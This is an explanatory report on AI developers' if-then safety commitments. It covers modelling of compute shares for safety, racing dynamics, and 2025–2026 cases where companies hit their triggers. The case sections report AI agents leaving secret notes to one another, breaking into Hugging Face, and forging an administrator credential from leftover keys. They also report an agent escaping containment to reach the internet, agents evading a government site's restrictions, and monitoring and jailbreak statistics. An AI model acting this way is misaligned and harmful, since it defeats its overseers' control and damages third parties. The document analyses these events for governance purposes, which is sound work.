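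Other uncertainties matter more. If capability research already gets more than 64 percent of the computing power, its share should fall, regardless of how much computing power customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that figure includes free users and internal use.

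The timing of safety work also matters. Suppose customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth. The largest constant share of computing power that can then go to safety is 14.8 percent, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. A rule that does more of the safety work early cuts it to 51 percent for the same loss of service. This rule puts more than a third of computing power into safety at first and reduces the share to 5 percent by the time capability reaches the halfway point. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the early rule cuts it to 14 percent.

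A rule with one trigger can achieve most of this gain. A developer could devote 25.8 percent of its computing power to safety until capability reaches 0.3 and 5 percent afterward, which would leave a 52 percent chance of catastrophe. This if-then rule loosens a requirement as models become more capable, whereas most safety frameworks tighten theirs.

A developer that followed it would cut safety research before the most dangerous part of takeoff, trusting that earlier lessons would still apply. In the main scenario, those lessons apply fully, which seems optimistic because a safeguard that works on one model may fail on a more capable one.

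### Choosing a rule before knowing how safety research works

Gan then considers a regulator who must set the three shares in advance and keep them constant. The regulator faces 13 possible scenarios for safety research: the main one, nine that change a single feature, and three that combine several changes. For example, safety research might be a quarter as productive as expected, or lose half its value as models grow stronger. It might also advance capability, with each unit of computing power spent on safety contributing a fifth as much to progress as a unit spent on capability research.

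Gan tried 11,804 rules for dividing the computing power and chose one by minimax regret, comparing each rule's chance of catastrophe with the chance under the best constant shares a regulator could set if they knew which assumption was right. If customers can use all the computing power that capability research frees up after takeoff, the chosen rule gives 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers. The table shows how this rule performs under seven of the assumptions.

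| Assumption about safety research | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance under the fixed rule | Regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0.0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0.0 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0.0 |
| Half its value lost by the end of takeoff | 87.4% | 77.1% | 0.0 |
| All the danger from the final model continues after takeoff | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.0 |
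| Also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| Also advances capability, and benefits from growing computing power | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |

In the ten cases where safety work does not advance capability, the fixed rule comes within 0.28 points of the informed choice at every budget tested, and within 0.15 points at the main budget. In these cases the regulator knows in advance how much of the budget each rule will use and when each capability will arrive. The only unknown is how much protection a rule will provide, and that hardly changes which rule within the budget is best.

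The worst regret at the main budget, 5.9 points, occurs when safety work also advances capability. Extra safety research then speeds up development, so takeoff ends sooner and customers lose less. A regulator who knew this could fit more safety research within the same limits, but the fixed rule does not include this extra research. Learning whether safety work has this side effect would reduce the worst regret to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

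A board that saw only a rule's regret might be badly misled, because a rule with small regret can still be unsafe. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as expected, the fixed rule has zero regret, since no other constant rule within the same limits would do better, but it still leaves a 97 percent chance of catastrophe.

Inspectors would also find it hard to recognize safety research that advances capability. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish the code and results produced with the computing power they must devote to safety. A company that secretly used this computing power for capability research would then bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group admits that companies might keep their best algorithms out of safety research, making that research less relevant. It would therefore start with a minimum safety share of about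 5 percent and raise it once the arrangement worked. Publication removes the motive to cheat, but honest safety research could still advance capability, and publishing it would help rivals too.

The commitment test only compares constant rules with each other, so it does not measure what a regulator would gain by changing the shares over time. In the main scenario that gain is about seven points, much more than the regret in the ten cases. Gan also assumes that a single developer obeys the regulator, and models the rival only as a deadline.

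The catastrophe in the model is a loss of human control over AI, so the model covers only the two misalignment scenarios. It leaves out the possibility that some customers would use AI to cause harm, so serving more of them never adds to the danger. A rule that does well in the model could therefore do badly against misuse.

### Promising a risk limit and a deadline together

Fixing the division of computing power in advance determines when capabilities arrive but leaves the risk uncertain. A developer could instead promise to keep the risk below a limit and accept whatever delay that requires. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can guarantee limits on both monthly risk and delay.

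In the main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety knowledge, so safety researchers have to halve the risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if safety research gets all the computing power, which adds up to at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months in total: 18 for takeoff at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as expected (17.2 ÷ 30), no rule can keep both the risk and the delay within their limits.

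One simple plan works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as expected. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then runs the full-speed takeoff a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50, leaving the rest for safety research. At 69 percent productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. But customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive. If safety research is as productive as expected, a gentler version needs only 7.5 months of preparation, and customers lose 4.1 percent of five years' service.

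A company that promises to keep risk low without falling far behind is therefore assuming that its safety research will be productive enough for it to keep both promises, even if it has never made an estimate. It should decide in advance which promise to drop if the research disappoints.

The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when the danger is greatest and smarter models can help with safety research. It objects to constant shares of computing power partly because most of the extra time they gain comes early. Gan, by contrast, finds that a year-long pause usually works best at the start, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent.

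Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of what researchers learn early would otherwise be lost. In that case, the best pause starts after about nine months and leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Both conditions are plausible, and a larger rise in productivity would presumably make waiting more useful, so these results don't settle the dispute.

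A very late pause can increase the risk. In a simplified version of the model, this happens after about month 16 of the 18-month takeoff if safety research keeps its usual share. The existing AI system is dangerous and stays in use during the pause, and little of the takeoff remains in which new safety knowledge could reduce the risk. A commitment to halt at that stage should therefore restrict that system as well as stop work on the next one.

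### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) reaches a conclusion that seems to conflict with the success of fixed shares. It models a regulator and a firm that don't know whether a technology is good or bad. Both can learn by expanding it or by waiting, but neither can reverse an expansion. The firm may know more than the regulator, and may care more about the gains or less about the harm than society does.

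Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may advance by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled development itself, and revises it as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the firm can do as it likes. They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences their model allows. Roughly, a firm that is more eager than society to advance will hold back only when it has a good reason, and that reason will usually be good enough for society too.

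They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only such policy the regulator would never want to replace partway through. It therefore works even if the regulator can't bind itself in advance. This may not be true of a company that sets its own limit, because the company would revise the limit to suit its own interests.

The two models rate fixed and adaptive rules differently mainly because their regulators are uncertain about different things. In the ten cases where Gan's fixed rule does well, learning how productive safety research is would hardly change the best affordable rule. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, news about whether the technology is good or bad changes how far development should go. The results are consistent, since Gan's fixed rule loses several points in the cases where new information would change what the regulator can afford. Gan's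 regulator also chooses once and learns nothing afterward, while Koh and Sanguanmoo's receives evidence throughout.

A developer can fix the number in a commitment now if none of the evidence it expects would change the right response. Otherwise, it should fix the procedure for changing the number, as an interest-rate rule does.

Some fixed rules have a greater effect as AI progress speeds up. The AI Futures Project's rule, for example, would ban using a new model for AI research for nine months. If progress became five times as fast, a nine-month-old model would be five times as far behind the newest one. The group argues that people who doubt a fast takeoff could accept this rule because they would expect it to make little difference.

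That makes the ban one of the more promising rules for people who disagree about speed, though it mainly addresses misalignment. The group expects that companies would often release new models to the public before using them for their own research. This would give society more time to adapt, but it would do nothing to stop criminals from using those models.

### Rules when a rival can respond

A developer deciding whether to slow down also has to consider what its rivals will do. According to Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors analyze how the wish to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. In that model, each developer chooses once between speed and safety, so none can respond to a rival's choice.

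Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety improves at a constant rate, whatever the firms do, but more slowly than they can develop AI. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms care only about profit, so they hold back only if doing so is more profitable.

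Suppose two evenly matched firms are at the safety threshold, safety improves half as fast as they can develop AI, and racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year. If they slowed down to match safety, their profits would grow by only 10 percent a year. Both firms would still do better by slowing down if racing carried a risk equivalent to more than a 10 percent chance of disaster per year.

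This shared interest isn't always enough to prevent a race. At low levels of danger, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its behavior alone. Lasting restraint is not an equilibrium at these levels when the firms start even at the safety threshold. At high levels, the firms can sustain pacing, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, both are possible, so two firms in identical circumstances might race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. A public if-then commitment could help here by making restraint the expected outcome, provided the rival believes it.

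The pacing strategy is itself conditional. A firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the safety threshold and waits until safety improves or its rival catches up. Evenly matched firms pause if they are only a little above the threshold but race if they are far above it. An agreement made late could therefore fail even though the danger is greater by then.

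Pacing also becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh take this as a reason for transparency about internal models. If a developer's commitment depends on what its competitors do, a trigger based only on publicly released models could fire too late.

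## What happened when companies' triggers were reached?

Gan's regulator always knows how capable the newest AI model is, so a rule tied to capability takes effect on time. Real companies have to test their models to find out, then decide whether to keep a promise that may delay a product. Since 2025, several companies have reached one of their own triggers, and OpenAI has also stopped work for reasons that no published trigger covered.

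In these cases, companies acted against misuse before any known harm, but they usually acted against misalignment only after a model had done something it shouldn't have. This evidence is limited because five of the seven cases in the table come from OpenAI between July and September 2026, and most of the information comes from the companies themselves. No company named a takeoff speed, so the scenarios in the last column are judgments.

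| Case | Trigger and evidence | Response | Delay | Scenario the commitment was written for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Weapons threshold; tests could not rule it out | ASL-3 filters and security | None, since safeguards were ready at launch | Slow misuse |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | "High" biology threshold; no definitive evidence | Extra safeguards | None, since safeguards were ready at launch | Slow misuse |
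| OpenAI's long-running model, by July 20, 2026 | Unwanted actions during internal use | Access paused, then partly restored | Not published | No published trigger; fits slow misalignment |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | The incident itself | Two-week pause in some training | Some work stopped at once; the longer pause probably began by August 4 | No published trigger; fits misalignment at either speed |
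| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | "Critical" cyber threshold; tests could not rule it out | Stricter security and monitoring, delayed release | A day to announce the first steps, 25 more to confirm the threshold | Fast misuse, and partly misalignment |
| OpenAI's research agent, September 20, 2026 | Internet access that the safety case had assumed impossible | One run stopped, then a wider pause until October 1 | More than two hours for the run, about five days to announce the wider pause | Misalignment at either speed |
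| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28, 2026 | Unpublished standard for unauthorized behavior | Release delayed | None, since it came before release | Slow misalignment |

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold would be an eighth case, and the only one in which the threshold was written mainly for a fast takeoff. The decision is too recent to show how well the response works.

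### Biological weapons in 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. The company had not established that the model could significantly help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. But it could no longer rule this out through testing, so it adopted the protections as a precaution.

OpenAI did much the same that summer. In June it described the safeguards and outside testing it was preparing as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having reached that threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind took precautions with its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model in August. These decisions fit the pattern Bengio and colleagues found across several developers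 in 2025.

These cases come closest of all to what Karnofsky had in mind. The companies had built the safeguards before they needed them, so they could respond on the day of release. They also acted while still uncertain instead of waiting for proof, which kept a safety margin.

Nobody can say whether the safeguards prevented an attack or were unnecessary, because there was no known attack to compare with. The commitments were also relatively easy to keep, because the companies controlled when customers got the models and could still release them once the safeguards were in place. A commitment that requires a company to stop work is harder to keep.

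### Astra reaches the "Critical" threshold

Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing, was that harder case. On the night of August 6, 2026, after a few days of test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in the model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

A model meets the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

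OpenAI began to isolate its test environments more strictly, better protect the model's weights and monitor all of Astra's work as an agent. It paused Astra work that did not yet meet the new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, while staff used smaller experiments to check the models' behavior and the new safeguards.

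OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), making it the first model to receive that rating. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

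Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, Astra's code escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control. These results are much stronger evidence than a quiz score because Astra did the dangerous task itself on real software.

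The confirmation changed little. By September 1 the large training run had already been back underway for four days, and in the same announcement OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The important decision came in August, when the company acted because it could not rule out the danger. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have lost 25 days of preparation.

OpenAI released Astra before its second pause. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11 customers were using the model so heavily that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. At most five weeks had passed from first doubt to public release. That is quick for safeguards against a model of this kind, and OpenAI, which wanted to sell Astra, also decided when the safeguards were sufficient.

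### The threshold or the break-in?

OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

The dates suggest that the two-week pause began before the written trigger was reached. OpenAI has since explained that smaller-scale work followed the pause, and this work was already under way on August 18. The pause must therefore have begun by August 4, two days before the company decided that Astra might be Critical. Early test results may still have added to the concern.

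Reaching the trigger did make OpenAI's response stricter. OpenAI already required monitoring when it trained or evaluated strong models with tools. From August 7 it monitored every use of Astra with tools, and Astra work had to meet the highest security standard before it could resume. So the break-in probably stopped the training, and the trigger then raised the standard for restarting it.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but no published trigger required anyone to act on them. Forlini reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference the agents had been leaving one another secret notes for months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training may have unintentionally reinforced some of the behavior behind the attack.

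OpenAI did act on early signs with another model, which was trained to work on problems for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that tests before deployment had missed, and paused access. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company turned the failures into new tests, improved the training, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access and gave users more control.

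In a slow misalignment scenario, early failures are small enough to study, and a developer should learn from them in this way. But the company published its account on July 20, the same month as the break-in, and what it learned from one model came too late to protect it from others.

### One threshold for two dangers

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers what a model can do without human help, though the obvious worry in this category is criminal misuse. An AI agent that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous whether a criminal directs it or it acts on its own. In September, OpenAI explicitly treated these as two routes to the same harm and required safeguards against each.

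OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably as a defense against criminals. In tests that used jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a criminal can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows why OpenAI needs the filters and account monitoring it has behind the refusals.

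OpenAI addressed misalignment by training the model to respect security restrictions and stay within its assigned task. It also extended its internal monitoring to the public version, where the system can stop an agent that appears to be doing something unauthorized. The company then tested whether models would repeat the break-in by giving them the hardest tasks from the evaluation the agents had been trying to pass and leaving the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the bait in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

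That is a large improvement, though Astra may have recognized the bait as a test. Another internal model from the same family had behaved worse. Axios reports that it found signing-key material that other agents had left behind and used it to create an administrator account credential. By the end of September, OpenAI was also holding back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the company had to weigh this persistence against unauthorized behavior, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

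A trigger written for hacking can therefore also guard against misalignment if the response covers both. But it would not have prevented the break-in, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had rated Sol High, one level below Critical, and at that level its framework required safeguards before release but not during development. Running thousands of agents inside the company can be too dangerous at a skill level that would be tolerable if the main worry were misuse by customers.

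The biological triggers of 2025 are even less likely to cover both misuse and misalignment, since filters on laboratory advice don't restrain a misaligned agent. Hacking is unusual because the skill that helps a criminal break into a bank also helps an AI agent escape its test environment.

### The second pause

OpenAI's second pause had a clearer cause. On September 20, a research agent was answering questions using a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the system that blocked internet addresses. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot.

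TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected the escape quickly, but an automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied here, staff took about five times the allowed time. A developer therefore needs to rehearse its shutdowns as well as its alerts.

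OpenAI's explanation for widening the pause suggests that the failure of an assumption in a safety case could be a useful trigger. Its safety case for the training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and the incident proved this false. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI first stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. The wider pause covered training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models.

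A developer could turn this into a general rule that if an assumption in a safety case proves false, all work that depends on it stops. Nobody would have to predict the exact incident. The rule also suits misalignment better than a capability score does, because a model can't avoid triggering it by doing badly on a test. But it works only if someone has listed the right assumptions.

Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack its own system again to look for others. It also abandoned training of the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment. Work resumed on October 1. OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the conditions for restarting, but outsiders at least knew what they were.

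Some reports, such as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, connect the pause with agents' behavior on government websites, which became public at about the same time. But OpenAI's own report names the September 20 escape as the cause, which is more convincing because the conditions for restarting match it.

The government incidents show a separate weakness in incident triggers, which can't help other companies or the victim until they know about the incident. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian health statistics website in June, and that the authorities did not hear about it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

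### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If half of its models' use were monitored, the increase would be 10 percent across all the models it runs, and a smaller share of its total computing power, which also includes training. The figure varies a lot by type of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers will not pay directly for the extra computing.

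The monitoring uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions in detail. Before the break-in, OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest, which was cheaper but left gaps.

The safeguards also burden customers in other ways. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), they can mistake legitimate activity for an attack and stop it, even if it has nothing to do with security. Long tasks may also be stopped.

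The pauses were short by comparison. For most of the work affected, they totaled about 20 days, or roughly 5 percent of a year, though the largest run was delayed longer. Experts told *Fortune* that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. None of these figures includes the value of delayed research or lost sales, so they can't replace the invented burdens in the comparison of sample commitments. They do suggest that a leading company can afford monitoring and brief halts.

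### Would earlier promises have required a halt?

Some people who want a longer pause argue for retroactive if-then commitments. They ask what conditions a sensible person would have set in, say, 2020, and want companies to act as if they had agreed to those conditions. One such condition might have been to stop if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done things that fit this description. On this view, companies should stop until safety researchers agree on the necessary protections and the companies have put them in place.

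People get used to each new warning sign, so a condition that would have alarmed them in advance can seem ordinary once it happens. Writing conditions down early is supposed to prevent this, but companies wrote down few of them in 2020.

One reply is that the imagined conditions were badly specified. "Appears to deceive people" could cover an agent that hides a break-in, a chatbot that invents an excuse, or a model in an experiment designed to produce deception. Someone writing in 2020 might not have foreseen how easily a language model could produce all three, and might have wanted to stop only for the first. A critic looking back can also pick the conditions that came true and forget the ones that didn't.

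Advocates answer that the exact wording matters little, since a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if nobody has proved that it is. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted a similar principle when they acted on dangers they could not rule out, but they responded with filters, security measures and limited pauses. A vague condition is much harder to defend when it triggers a complete halt that can't end until researchers agree, because they may never agree.

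The reply is weaker when the condition is narrow. The commitment "Stop if AI agents break into another company without instructions" is easy to understand and would have sounded reasonable in 2020, and its condition was met in July 2026. OpenAI then stopped some of its training. The remaining dispute is over how much work should have stopped, for how long, and who should have decided.

Retroactive commitments are therefore more useful as a check than as a binding rule. A developer that dismisses a warning sign it would once have taken seriously should be able to explain what it has learned since then. If it has learned only that stopping would be expensive, the original condition was probably right.

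### How assessors scored the written frameworks

An outside evaluation from December 2025 had already found many of the weaknesses that appeared the following summer. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted each one. They published each of the 780 scores with quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

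Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by matching the best of the twelve on every criterion. That score is 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal just by copying one another.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
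|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where other industries already offer examples. The top scores are lowest for risk analysis, which suggests it is difficult for everyone. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without giving a way to measure them.

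Three of the findings are directly relevant to what happened in 2026. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already listed, and OpenAI's worst surprises came from behavior that its tests had not covered. Measures against loss of control were mostly plans for research, and companies mostly responded to misalignment after an incident. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

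Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment, without judging how good it was. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment. Their criteria follow a risk management model that one of them, Siméon Campos, had developed with others, so a company with a different but sensible approach might score badly. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

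A framework's score is also a poor guide to what its company will do. OpenAI's September pause did not depend on any published capability threshold, so even a careful reader of its framework could not have predicted it. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold companies to account.
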